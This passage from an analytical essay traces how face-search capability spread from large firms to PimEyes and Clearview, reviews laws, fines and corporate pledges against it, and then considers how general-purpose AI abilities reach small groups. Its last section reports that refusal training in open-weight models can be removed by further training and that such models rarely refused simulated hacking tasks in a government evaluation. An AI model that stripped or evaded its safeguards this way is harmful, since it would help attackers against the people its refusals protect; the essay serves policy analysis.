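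These cases make it less clear that face search mainly gives the powerful more power over everyone else. Gobronidze argues that governments and large companies would use it to control people if no one else had it, an argument that also supports his business. A protester and an immigration officer can now each try to identify the other, but the officer also has government records and the power to arrest.

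### Meta's glasses

Meta is now reconsidering its earlier restraint. It wanted to put face recognition into its first camera glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). By 2025 it was working on the idea again, and The Information linked the change to less aggressive regulators in Washington. In February 2026 the New York Times published an internal memo about a feature called Name Tag, which Meta intended to introduce at a conference for blind people and then offer to everyone. The memo recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups that would normally attack the company would be busy with other concerns.

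WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported in June 2026 that Meta had put core parts of NameTag into its Meta AI app as early as January. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. The feature was switched off, but three of its models were on users' phones: one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to turn them into embeddings. Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis.

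The code would have compared each face captured by the glasses with a gallery that Meta could update, stored on the phone. It would have notified the wearer of a match and saved unmatched faces in a folder marked "pending". Meta's head of communications replied that he could not answer questions about how it worked because "the feature does not exist". WIRED found that Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed one day after the report. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) gave a similar account.

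NameTag's danger would depend mostly on whose faces are in its gallery. Meta had not settled whether the glasses would identify strangers or only people the wearer already knew, according to MediaPost's *Meta Eyes Controversial Facial Recognition For Smart Glasses*. A version limited to acquaintances would mainly help people remember names, but one that covered everyone with a public Instagram account would come close to having PimEyes built into the glasses, with a better gallery and no need to upload a photo.

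By September 2026 Meta was facing a proposed class action over its NameTag feature. Meta said it had not released NameTag, had made no final decision and was not building a central face database (Sumsub, *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection*, 2026). That month it introduced glasses without a camera, which it will sell alongside the camera models (Holloway, *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds*, 2026).

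Allyn found in 2023 that most Silicon Valley observers expected competition to end the large companies' restraint eventually, as it had with chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That has not yet happened with face search. Ten years after FindFace, Meta had written most of the software but still hesitated to turn it on. A launch would matter even though the capability is old, because the glasses' app has been downloaded 50 million times. PimEyes claimed "tens of thousands" of subscribers in 2022, and if that means fewer than 100,000, the app has at least 500 times as many downloads. However, many people who downloaded the app do not own the glasses.

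### Harms, benefits and missing numbers

The best-documented harms involve sex and harassment. One heavy user of PimEyes told Hill he used it to find the real names of women in pornographic films, most of whom work under an alias because of the stigma. When he got bored with that, he searched for naked pictures of his female Facebook friends. He called himself a "digital peeping tom" and said he did nothing with what he found. The women had no way of knowing he had searched for them.

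Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, searched for her own face on PimEyes and found explicit photographs from an abusive audition in 2005, when she was 19. She had not known they were online. PimEyes accepted her opt-out request, but when the New York Times searched for her again a month later, with her permission, it got more than 100 results, including the explicit pictures. Gobronidze said the opt-out hides only photographs that closely resemble the one a person submits, so people have to repeat it with different pictures.

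Businesses use face search against people too. The owner of Madison Square Garden, a large arena in New York, built a gallery of lawyers' faces from the websites of firms suing his company. Hill went to a hockey game there with a lawyer from one of those firms. A guard stopped the lawyer by the time they had picked up their bags from the security scanner, and turned her away. Police have also relied too heavily on computer matches and arrested a handful of people who merely resembled a suspect.

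The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026) warns that stalkers and abusers would exploit face recognition in camera glasses. It cites a report about teenage girls who were frightened by classmates wearing Meta's glasses at school. The report shows that the girls were afraid of the cameras, but not that anyone had used the glasses to identify them.

Face search also has benefits. It has helped investigators identify a child abuser and people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. A technology executive told the New York Times that he regularly used PimEyes to identify people who harassed him on Twitter under false names but with real photographs. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and critic of Clearview, asked an audience to consider its use in identifying Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine so their bodies could be sent home, and admitted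 that such cases complicate the argument. Scarlett's search let her find the photographs before someone else used them against her, though she attributed this to luck and thought PimEyes should not exist.

Nobody knows how common any of this is. Most evidence comes from journalists, who look for striking cases, and from companies with something to sell. If PimEyes had only 20,000 subscribers, they could make up to 500,000 searches a day, but the real number could be a tiny fraction of that. Nobody outside the company knows what share of searches look for someone other than the user, and PimEyes does no audits to find out. Victims' reports cannot show how common the abuse is either, because someone who receives a threatening message at home rarely learns how the sender found the address.

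The evidence on benefits is just as weak. Officers who praise Clearview remember the cases it solved, and the company is unlikely to advertise wrong matches that wasted investigators' time. Police used the app in real cases for years before Clearview submitted its algorithm to NIST for testing. The cases above show that individuals can do serious harm with face search and that some do, but not whether this happens hundreds or hundreds of thousands of times a year.

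### The overall lag

The table gives the lag for face identification from four achievements by frontier actors, in years counted from one calendar year to the other.

| Start | To FindFace, 2016 | To PimEyes and Clearview, 2017 | To PimEyes as tested in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Bledsoe's first trials | 52 | 53 | 58 |
| 2011, Google says it has withheld face search | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2014, Facebook publishes DeepFace | 2 | 3 | 8 |
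| 2017, Facebook's hat demonstration | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The 53 years from 1964 mostly measure how long it took to invent a method that worked, since Bledsoe never reached PimEyes's level.

The six-year lag is counted from 2011, when Google had a system that could name some strangers. Google may have had it by 2010, which would make the lag seven years. But PimEyes and Clearview were aiming for a higher level of capability than Google's 50% for people photographed face-on. A small group may have matched Google's system before 2017 without anybody noticing, which would make six years too long. On the other hand, PimEyes was still unimpressive in about 2020.

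The best estimate of how long the modern method took to spread to small firms is three years, starting in 2014. DeepFace gave these firms something worth copying, and within three years they had the papers, training photographs, affordable computers and, if they wanted them, free models. If a search limited to one social network counts, the lag was about 20 months, from June 2014 to the launch of FindFace in February 2016.

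The last row is negative because FindFace was already public when Facebook's engineers demonstrated their hat. A regulator who waited for a large company to show a working product would have been a year too late. NTechLab was not necessarily ahead in technology, since Facebook could surely have built the hat sooner.

The gap between the first convincing system at a large company and a search engine run by a small firm was two to six years, for any reasonable choice of systems. Individuals then needed almost no extra time. When NTechLab released FindFace in February 2016, anyone who could use it had the capability that day, without understanding the method, owning a model or collecting photographs.

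## Laws and company policies against face search

Illinois restricted the collection of face scans more than seven years before FindFace appeared. Most other controls came after small firms had working search engines and anyone could download the methods, training photographs and models. These later controls could act on only two remaining inputs, the gallery and the willingness to offer a search.

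### Illinois's 2008 law

Illinois legislators wrote the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) mostly with fingerprints in mind. The act begins with findings about companies testing finger-scan payments at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. A person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The legislators also included scans of "hand or face geometry", so the law covered face embeddings six years before DeepFace.

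Before a private company collects a face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. It may not sell the scan or otherwise profit from it. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or for actual losses if higher. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing any further harm. The original law set these sums for each violation, which could mean each scan. A 2024 amendment limits a person to one payment for repeated scans by the same company.

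A search engine that held the faces of a million Illinois residents without their consent could owe $1 billion. A single law firm could bring the case without waiting for a regulator.

The best-known payout came from the 2015 suit over Facebook's tag suggestions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $650 million settlement in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), which gave each claimant at least $345. Facebook also had to turn off face recognition for users who had not opted in and delete class members' stored face templates, according to Government Technology's *Facebook Privacy Violation Lawsuit Reaches 650M Settlement*. By the time of the approval, more than 1.5 million people had filed claims. At $1,000 each, they alone could have won $1.5 billion, more than twice what Facebook paid.

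The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the same law in May 2020, together with groups representing survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers. Inside Privacy reported that in separate class actions, a federal court rejected Clearview's arguments that the right to free speech protected its work, that Illinois could not regulate conduct outside the state, and that the law's exemption for photographs applied to it. The plaintiffs in those cases objected to the measurements that Clearview extracted from photographs, rather than to the photographs themselves.

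Clearview and the ACLU settled in May 2022. ACLU of Illinois' *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* gives the terms:

- Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its gallery, apart from narrow exceptions in the Illinois law.
- For five years it may not give access to any Illinois state or local agency, including the police.
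- It must stop offering free trials to police officers without their employers' knowledge.
- Illinois residents can upload a photograph to have their faces blocked from search results, and Clearview must spend $50,000 advertising this.
- For five years it must try to filter out photographs taken in or uploaded from Illinois.

Private individuals can therefore no longer get the app, as one billionaire did to look up his daughter's date. But Clearview also called the settlement "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*, with some reason, because it kept nearly all its government customers as well as its gallery, which has since more than tripled in size. The five-year limits expire in 2027.

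Clearview could not afford large damages, so it settled the class actions by offering the people in its gallery a payment equal to 23% of the company's value if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of its revenue over a set period. The appeal court's opinion, in FindLaw's *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, values the stake at about $51.75 million, based on the company's $225 million valuation in January 2024. If 10 million people claimed, each would get about $5 before legal fees.

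The settlement put no new limits on Clearview's business. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, complained that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they had called unlawful. Because they were to be paid in equity, class members would also have gained from every new customer Clearview signed up. On 13 July 2026 the appeal court threw out the settlement because the people who were to get the least had no representative of their own in the negotiations. People from Illinois were to get ten shares each, people from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges did not object to the lack of an injunction or to payment in equity, so a revised deal could look much the same.

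Some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers had wanted to keep litigating until Clearview went bankrupt. Bankruptcy would have punished its investors, but the gallery might have survived, since it would have been one of the most valuable assets left to sell.

### Why an early law was not enough

Illinois's 2008 law has changed more company behaviour than any later one, partly because it passed early. No company sold face search to the public then, so hardly anyone had a business to defend against the bill. Many more companies had a stake by 2017, when Washington state passed a biometric law without a right to sue.

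Texas shows that passing a law early does little by itself. A similar law took effect there in 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the first lawsuit came in 2022. By then FindFace had opened and closed, and Clearview had scraped billions of faces. The suit was against Meta, which settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. Private plaintiffs in Illinois had sued the company, then called Facebook, seven years before Texas did.

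Europe also had a broad law fairly early. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and generally forbids companies to process biometric data to identify people without their explicit consent. It was in force for most of PimEyes's growth and did not stop it. PimEyes claimed 100 million faces in 2018, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2020), the data protection authority of a German state. By 2020 it was advertising 900 million.

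The right to sue and the size of the damages therefore seem to matter more than the date, and so does the defendant's location. Facebook and Clearview are American companies with American bank accounts. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Illinois residents also sued PimEyes in 2023, naming six companies, its two founders and its current owner as defendants. PimEyes was still selling searches in 2026.

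### European fines

In May 2021 privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom, according to Fortune (2021). Biometric Update reported that Italy fined the company €20 million in March 2022, the UK £7.5 million in May and Greece €20 million in July. France fined it €20 million that October and added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total more than €100 million, about half of Clearview's 2024 valuation.

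Regulators have found it much easier to fine Clearview than to collect the money. The company says it does no business in the EU, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek news outlet Solomon, describes how Clearview avoided the fines. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, which could put Clearview's executives personally at risk if they travel to Europe.

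In Britain, Clearview has fought the fine in court, where the main question is whether the law applies to it. A foreign company with no British office comes under the UK's version of the GDPR if it monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. The first tribunal to hear the case ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. According to Gikay, in *What is the EU doing on AI facial-scraping recognition*, the tribunal held that turning a photograph into a biometric profile reveals nothing about how a person behaves. Searching the profiles could count as monitoring, but foreign government agencies did the searching, and British law does not cover them. France's regulator interprets monitoring more broadly, to include profiling people's preferences and behaviour.

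A higher tribunal sided largely with the regulator in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues, as described by Clearview's opponent Privacy International:

- If Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, it loses.
- If it does not, its work may still be closely enough related to its customers' monitoring to bring it under the law.
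- Even then, Clearview argues that the law exempts this work because the customers are foreign states.

Privacy International replies that only governments can claim such protection, not a private company that sells to them. If Clearview's argument succeeded, a face search company could escape the law by selling only to foreign police.

### Leaving a country without deleting its people

A regulator can drive a firm out of a market or make it remove residents from its gallery. Clearview has repeatedly left markets under regulatory pressure. It left Canada in July 2020 while privacy commissioners were investigating it, and it now says it does not serve the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Police in these places lost a tool that some had used without proper authority. In Canada alone, 30 police agencies had held accounts.

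Residents of Canada and Australia gained much less. An American officer can still search for a Canadian whose photograph Clearview scraped. In February 2021 Canada's commissioners found that the company had carried out illegal mass surveillance, and asked it to stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete those it had. Clearview refused. Three provinces then issued binding orders, and a court in British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. Australia's regulator also ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and destroy those it held. In August 2024 the regulator announced that it would not pursue the company further, although it had no confirmation that Clearview had obeyed.

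Deletion by country is also technically difficult, because an embedding does not record a person's nationality and the web address of a photograph is a poor clue to where the person lives. In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, PimEyes owner Gobronidze said that if his software finds a white person on a Japanese website, it cannot determine whether that person comes from Europe or the United States. Clearview's filter for Illinois has the same weakness, because it would miss a photograph of a Chicago resident on a beach in Florida.

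The alternative is to let residents opt out one at a time. In January 2021 Hamburg's regulator ordered Clearview to delete the biometric data of one man who had complained. To opt out, people must know about the company and send it a photograph, and the company must keep some record of their face to recognise it in new pictures.

This difficulty explains why Clearview is still fighting in Britain, where it says it has no customers. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company argues that a deletion order could end its business. Clearview has an interest in exaggerating the danger, but if it can't reliably separate British faces from the rest, it might have to delete a large part of its gallery to be sure of complying.

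Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover collections used only to train models, as long as nobody uses them to identify the people pictured.

The EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of face images for recognition databases took effect nine years after FindFace launched, and its penalties are weakest for the small firms most likely to break it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If PimEyes had 20,000 subscribers who each paid $30 a month, its revenue would be $7.2 million a year and its maximum fine about $500,000.

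### PimEyes changes address

PimEyes began in Poland, where an EU regulator could have visited its office. After netzpolitik.org reported critically on it in 2020, the company moved to the Seychelles and then to Belize. Its founders sold it in 2020, according to Biometric Update. Gobronidze works in Georgia, and the company now gives an address in Dubai.

Stefan Brink, the head of the German authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg, opened proceedings against PimEyes in May 2021 and warned in the authority's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021) that people were about to lose their anonymity. A year later he was still waiting for an answer, and Gobronidze said no letter had reached his lawyers.

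The case in Hamburg went on longer. On 31 July 2020, someone complained to the city's regulator, asking what data PimEyes held on them and asking for it to be deleted. According to a log kept by noyb, which took up the complaint, the regulator said in August 2022 that it could not enforce a decision. It also thought Poland's regulator could not take the case unless someone proved that PimEyes still had an establishment there. In October 2023, noyb sent the Hamburg regulator entries from the Polish company register.

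PimEyes's gallery roughly tripled in the first three years of the complaint. After more than five years, the Hamburg data regulator concluded that PimEyes had probably acted unlawfully. It sent the company a letter but took no further action, because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not reply. On 30 April 2026 noyb announced that it was suing the regulator (MLex, *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes*, 2026).

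A company with about 20 core staff, such as PimEyes, can change its registered address for very little money, unlike Facebook with its offices, advertisers and data centres. Threatening to close a national market also puts little pressure on PimEyes. Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org in 2022 that he had 86 subscribers in Germany, who at $30 each would bring in about $2,600 a month. German faces are worth more to him than German customers, because subscribers anywhere can search for them. PimEyes had already chosen to block users in Russia, Iran and Syria, so it could easily have blocked users in Germany too, but this would not have protected Germans from searches made elsewhere.

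The Hamburg regulator hardly tried to enforce the law against PimEyes, so the case does not prove that small firms are beyond the law. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the regulator apparently never checked whether the company's changing addresses were real. noyb says that regulators could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against Gobronidze himself. PimEyes needs banks to take subscriptions and computers to store its gallery, and registering the company somewhere new does not move either. Nobody has tested whether cutting off these services would work. A determined owner could find other suppliers, but each switch would cost more than registering a new address.

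Governments have also been inconsistent. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained about PimEyes to Britain's privacy regulator in 2022. Eighteen months later, Biometric Update's *PimEyes* news page reported that British police had used the site more than 2,000 times. In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected when activists used PimEyes to name immigration officers. The company told her that authorities had "identified no violations" (quoted in her reply, Blackburn 2025), which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg regulator's view. She also asked how PimEyes checks that users search only for themselves.

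### Company pledges

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American companies restricted their face recognition products. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a federal law governed their use of the technology. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, according to The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition*.

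Police could still get most of what these pledges withheld from other companies. Amazon rented out a trained model, which many other developers could also supply, and police used it to search their own gallery, such as a county's mugshots. Clearview offered a model and a gallery together, and its searches for American police passed a million in 2022 and doubled the next year. The pledges may have slowed some police forces down, but no one has measured this. IBM's pledge also left it room to win a British government contract in 2023, worth about £55 million, for a biometrics platform that includes face matching.

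Facebook went further in November 2021, when it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, according to PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021). The deletion was valuable because neither hackers nor governments could then obtain the templates. But Facebook kept the photographs and the DeepFace software, so the change was easy to reverse. Recomputing embeddings for a billion photographs would cost about $13,000 at the processing speed and prices used earlier for ArcFace. Meta later wrote the NameTag code for its glasses. It told reporters that it was only exploring the idea, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*.

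### Trade restrictions on Chinese firms

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, three leading Chinese face recognition companies, on its Entity List for their role in repressing Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American companies need a licence to sell listed firms chips, software and other controlled goods, and the department usually refuses to grant one. It added CloudWalk to the list in 2020 and DeepGlint in 2021.

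The restrictions mainly limit access to computing power. They do not cover published papers or open-source code, so listed companies could still use the same methods as everyone else. The few graphics processors needed to train a good face model are also hard to keep from any company.

A further measure in December 2021 barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. This delayed the company's stock market listing by a few weeks, but it still raised about $740 million in Hong Kong. SenseTime's revenue rose from about 3 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021. It might have grown faster without the restrictions, and shortages of advanced chips probably hurt its work on larger AI models more than its face recognition. The restrictions were irrelevant to small groups, since neither Clearview nor PimEyes depended on goods the department was withholding.

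### Did the controls work?

The table counts years from FindFace's release in 2016, by calendar year.

| Control | Main input it acts on | Years from FindFace | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, 2008 | Willingness, gallery | −8 | Facebook paid $650 million; Clearview had to settle |
| GDPR, 2018 | Gallery | +2 | Clearview gave up European customers but kept European faces; PimEyes left Poland |
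| US trade restrictions, 2019 | Computing power | +3 | No visible effect on face search by small firms |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pledges, 2020 | Willingness, trained model | +4 | Police used other suppliers |
| Canadian and Australian orders, 2021 | Gallery | +5 | Clearview stayed out of both markets; no confirmed deletion |
| Facebook shutdown, 2021 | Willingness, gallery | +5 | Over a billion templates deleted; Meta later wrote new code |
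| ACLU settlement, 2022 | Willingness | +6 | Clearview stopped most private sales; its gallery more than tripled |
| EU scraping ban, 2025 | Gallery | +9 | PimEyes still operating in 2026 |

One can argue that the controls failed, since anyone with $30 can still identify many strangers from a photograph. The two largest known galleries built by small firms kept growing while regulators investigated them. Removing one company would not remove the capability either. When netzpolitik.org asked what would happen if PimEyes shut down, Gobronidze said that others could invent the same thing and that "there will still be copies out there".

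One reason to think these laws and policies worked is that few people use face search. Google, Meta and Microsoft have billions of customers, yet none offers them a search engine for strangers' faces. PimEyes, which leaves out social networks, claimed far fewer subscribers in 2022 than the number of users FindFace had gained in two months by searching a single social network. Almost all of FindFace's users were presumably in Russia. If Meta had built a similar tool for Facebook and Instagram, hundreds of millions of people might now be able to name anyone they passed in the street.

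Both accounts fit the fact that PimEyes exists and Google's version does not. Choosing between them requires knowing what the large companies would have done without the controls. Google had withheld its product by 2011, four years before the Illinois suit against Facebook, so fear of the Illinois law cannot be the whole explanation. Bad publicity and the threat of future laws were enough to stop Google at the time.

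Better evidence comes from products that companies release in some states but not others. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas. When Amazon's Ring added face recognition to its doorbells in December 2025, it excluded the same two states and Portland, Oregon, which has its own restrictions. Each company had the same software and reputation everywhere, and only the law differed. Both cases show that a law with large damages can stop a large company from releasing a product that it releases elsewhere, although neither product identifies strangers on the open web.

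No comparable evidence exists for small firms. Such evidence would require counts of face searches before and after a control took effect, and a way to tell whether customers who lost one service moved to another. For example, Clearview's private customers had to stop using it in 2022, and nobody outside PimEyes knows how many of them signed up there. Whether customers switch hardly matters to a woman with a stalker, because one working search engine is enough to find her.

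Meta may soon release glasses that name strangers, which would be a clearer test of the controls on large companies. If it releases them everywhere except Illinois and Texas, state laws were holding it back. If it releases them in those states too, the laws were weaker than they looked, and the long delay was due more to public opinion.

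## How the abilities of general-purpose models reach small groups

A face model does one thing, but a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks. A single model can therefore give its users several dangerous abilities. A small group can get these abilities in five ways: training its own model, downloading an open-weight one, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (distillation), stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters), or paying to use a closed model. Almost no small group can afford to train its own model, but paid access requires little more than a credit card.

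### Training a model from scratch

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and their account comes down to

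p = A(H(i))

where i is the money spent, H converts money into calculations, and A converts calculations into performance, p. Improvements in H and A have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford to reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the richest developers can go beyond that level.

If an ability appears once a model's performance passes some threshold, a company with a huge budget would reach it first, a smaller firm some years later, and an individual later still. By then the company would have moved on to abilities that the other two couldn't afford.

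A short formula gives the individual's wait. If training costs K today and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will be K/fᵗ after t years. A group with a budget of B can afford it once K/fᵗ = B, so

t = ln(K/B) / ln(f)

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. A group with $100,000 could afford to train a comparable model after about 6.3 years if costs fall threefold each year, or after 3 years if they fall tenfold.

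In practice, costs have mostly fallen by closer to a factor of three a year. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together these cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. For language models, they cite a claim by the company Mosaic that it matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price.

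The Chinese company DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. If V3 and GPT-4 count as equals, the cost of training a model of that ability fell about 18-fold in 21 months. However, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation in September 2026 that the $5.6 million figure is misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models.

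| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Wait from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, 2006–2021 | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| GPT-3 to Mosaic, 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 6.0 years |
| Chips and image algorithms combined | 3.6 times | 5.4 years |
| Image classifier, 2017–2021 | 3.8 times | 5.2 years |
| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, 2023–2024 | 5.2 times | 4.2 years |

Most of these rates are old, and progress may be faster now. But $100 million is probably too low for a frontier model in 2026, though leading developers have disclosed little about their training runs since GPT-4. If costs fall 3.6-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the starting cost adds 1.8 years, so a small group would have to wait 7.2 years to afford a billion-dollar model. Even if costs fell tenfold a year, the wait would be four years.

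These figures also cover only the final training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. If the final run makes up a quarter of the total, the wait grows by another 1.1 years. A small group could shorten this extra wait by copying published methods, but it would still have to get them to work.

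By the time a group can train the old model for $100,000, a leading company that still spends $100 million can afford the equivalent of a thousand such training runs. Pilz and colleagues write that the largest developers were doubling their spending every two years. If that continued for the 5.4 years, they could afford the equivalent of more than 6,000 runs.

### Do the largest developers meet dangers first?

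Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will first appear in models from the developers who spend the most. If so, governments can for a time cover the worst risks by watching a few companies, and those companies can use that time to build defences with their stronger models.

The history of language models mostly fits this. Epoch AI points out that the main innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. In each, a frontier laboratory jumped ahead, and others then worked out what it had done and copied it. The lead can be short, though, and closing it can take much less computation. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴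 calculations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Pilz and colleagues started with three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and people can use only models they have trained themselves. Dropping the first two strengthens the leaders' position. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leaders now keep many of their algorithms secret and design some of their own chips. Dropping the third makes the leaders' advantage much less useful for safety, because a small group can get a frontier model's abilities without spending what it takes to train one.

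How dangerous a model is also depends less on spending when the model is specialised. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a modest laboratory could build such a tool before any large company did.

A developer can be the first to have a capability without being the first to notice it, because tests before release can miss what users find a year later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists ways users have drawn new abilities out of finished models, such as asking them to reason step by step or connecting them to other software.

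Followers catch up more easily where extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give face recognition as an example of a technology with very low error rates. This fits NIST's 2021 tests, in which public methods and the best commercial systems performed almost equally well. Hacking may be different, because an attacker's success depends partly on how good the defender's tools are.

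### Downloading a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model instead of waiting for training to become affordable, just as programmers used free face models instead of training their own. They only have to wait for a developer to release a model that is good enough, and the best open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by months.

A group still needs computers, but it can rent them or buy access from a company that hosts the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives some prices. The institute had models attack a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest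 model did not get as far into the network, but a determined individual could afford even $85.

Some groups will want to run a model on their own machine, where nobody can monitor its use. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that ordinary hardware could seldom run frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

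Releasing weights is irreversible because every download is a complete working copy. If the developer deletes its own copy, the downloaded ones remain, as happened with Microsoft's face photographs. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, fix weaknesses, and withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights.

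Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of this training are stored in the parameters, so any copy of the model includes this safeguard. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, which can weaken or remove the refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. AISI calls such safeguards "often easily reversible". When it tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, they rarely refused, and the refusals did not delay the work.

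A released model can also become more dangerous over time, even though the file itself doesn't change. People keep finding better ways to prompt it and better software to connect it to, and the developer cannot tighten the safeguards in response.

Releasing a model's weights is not always a mistake. Hospitals and companies can run open-weight models without sending private data to anyone, and researchers can study them in ways that closed services do not allow. AISI uses them for some of its own safety research. But the developer has to weigh these benefits against the harms before knowing what later users will be able to do with the model.

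### Distillation

Distillation, in its current loose sense, means that a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce similar text. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique also used the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. Closed services do not reveal enough information for that.

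Distillation can greatly improve a small model on a narrow task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model on answers, including worked solutions, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on a test of school maths problems rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the worked solutions. On a harder maths test, the distilled versions scored between 12% and 16%, while the version trained on final answers scored 11%. The starting scores were so low that part of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

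Bigger students retain more. Epoch AI gives the scores of several models that learned from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time.

| Model | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
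| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scores well on MATH, but its score on the science test is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A group that checked only one test could badly misjudge the abilities it had copied.

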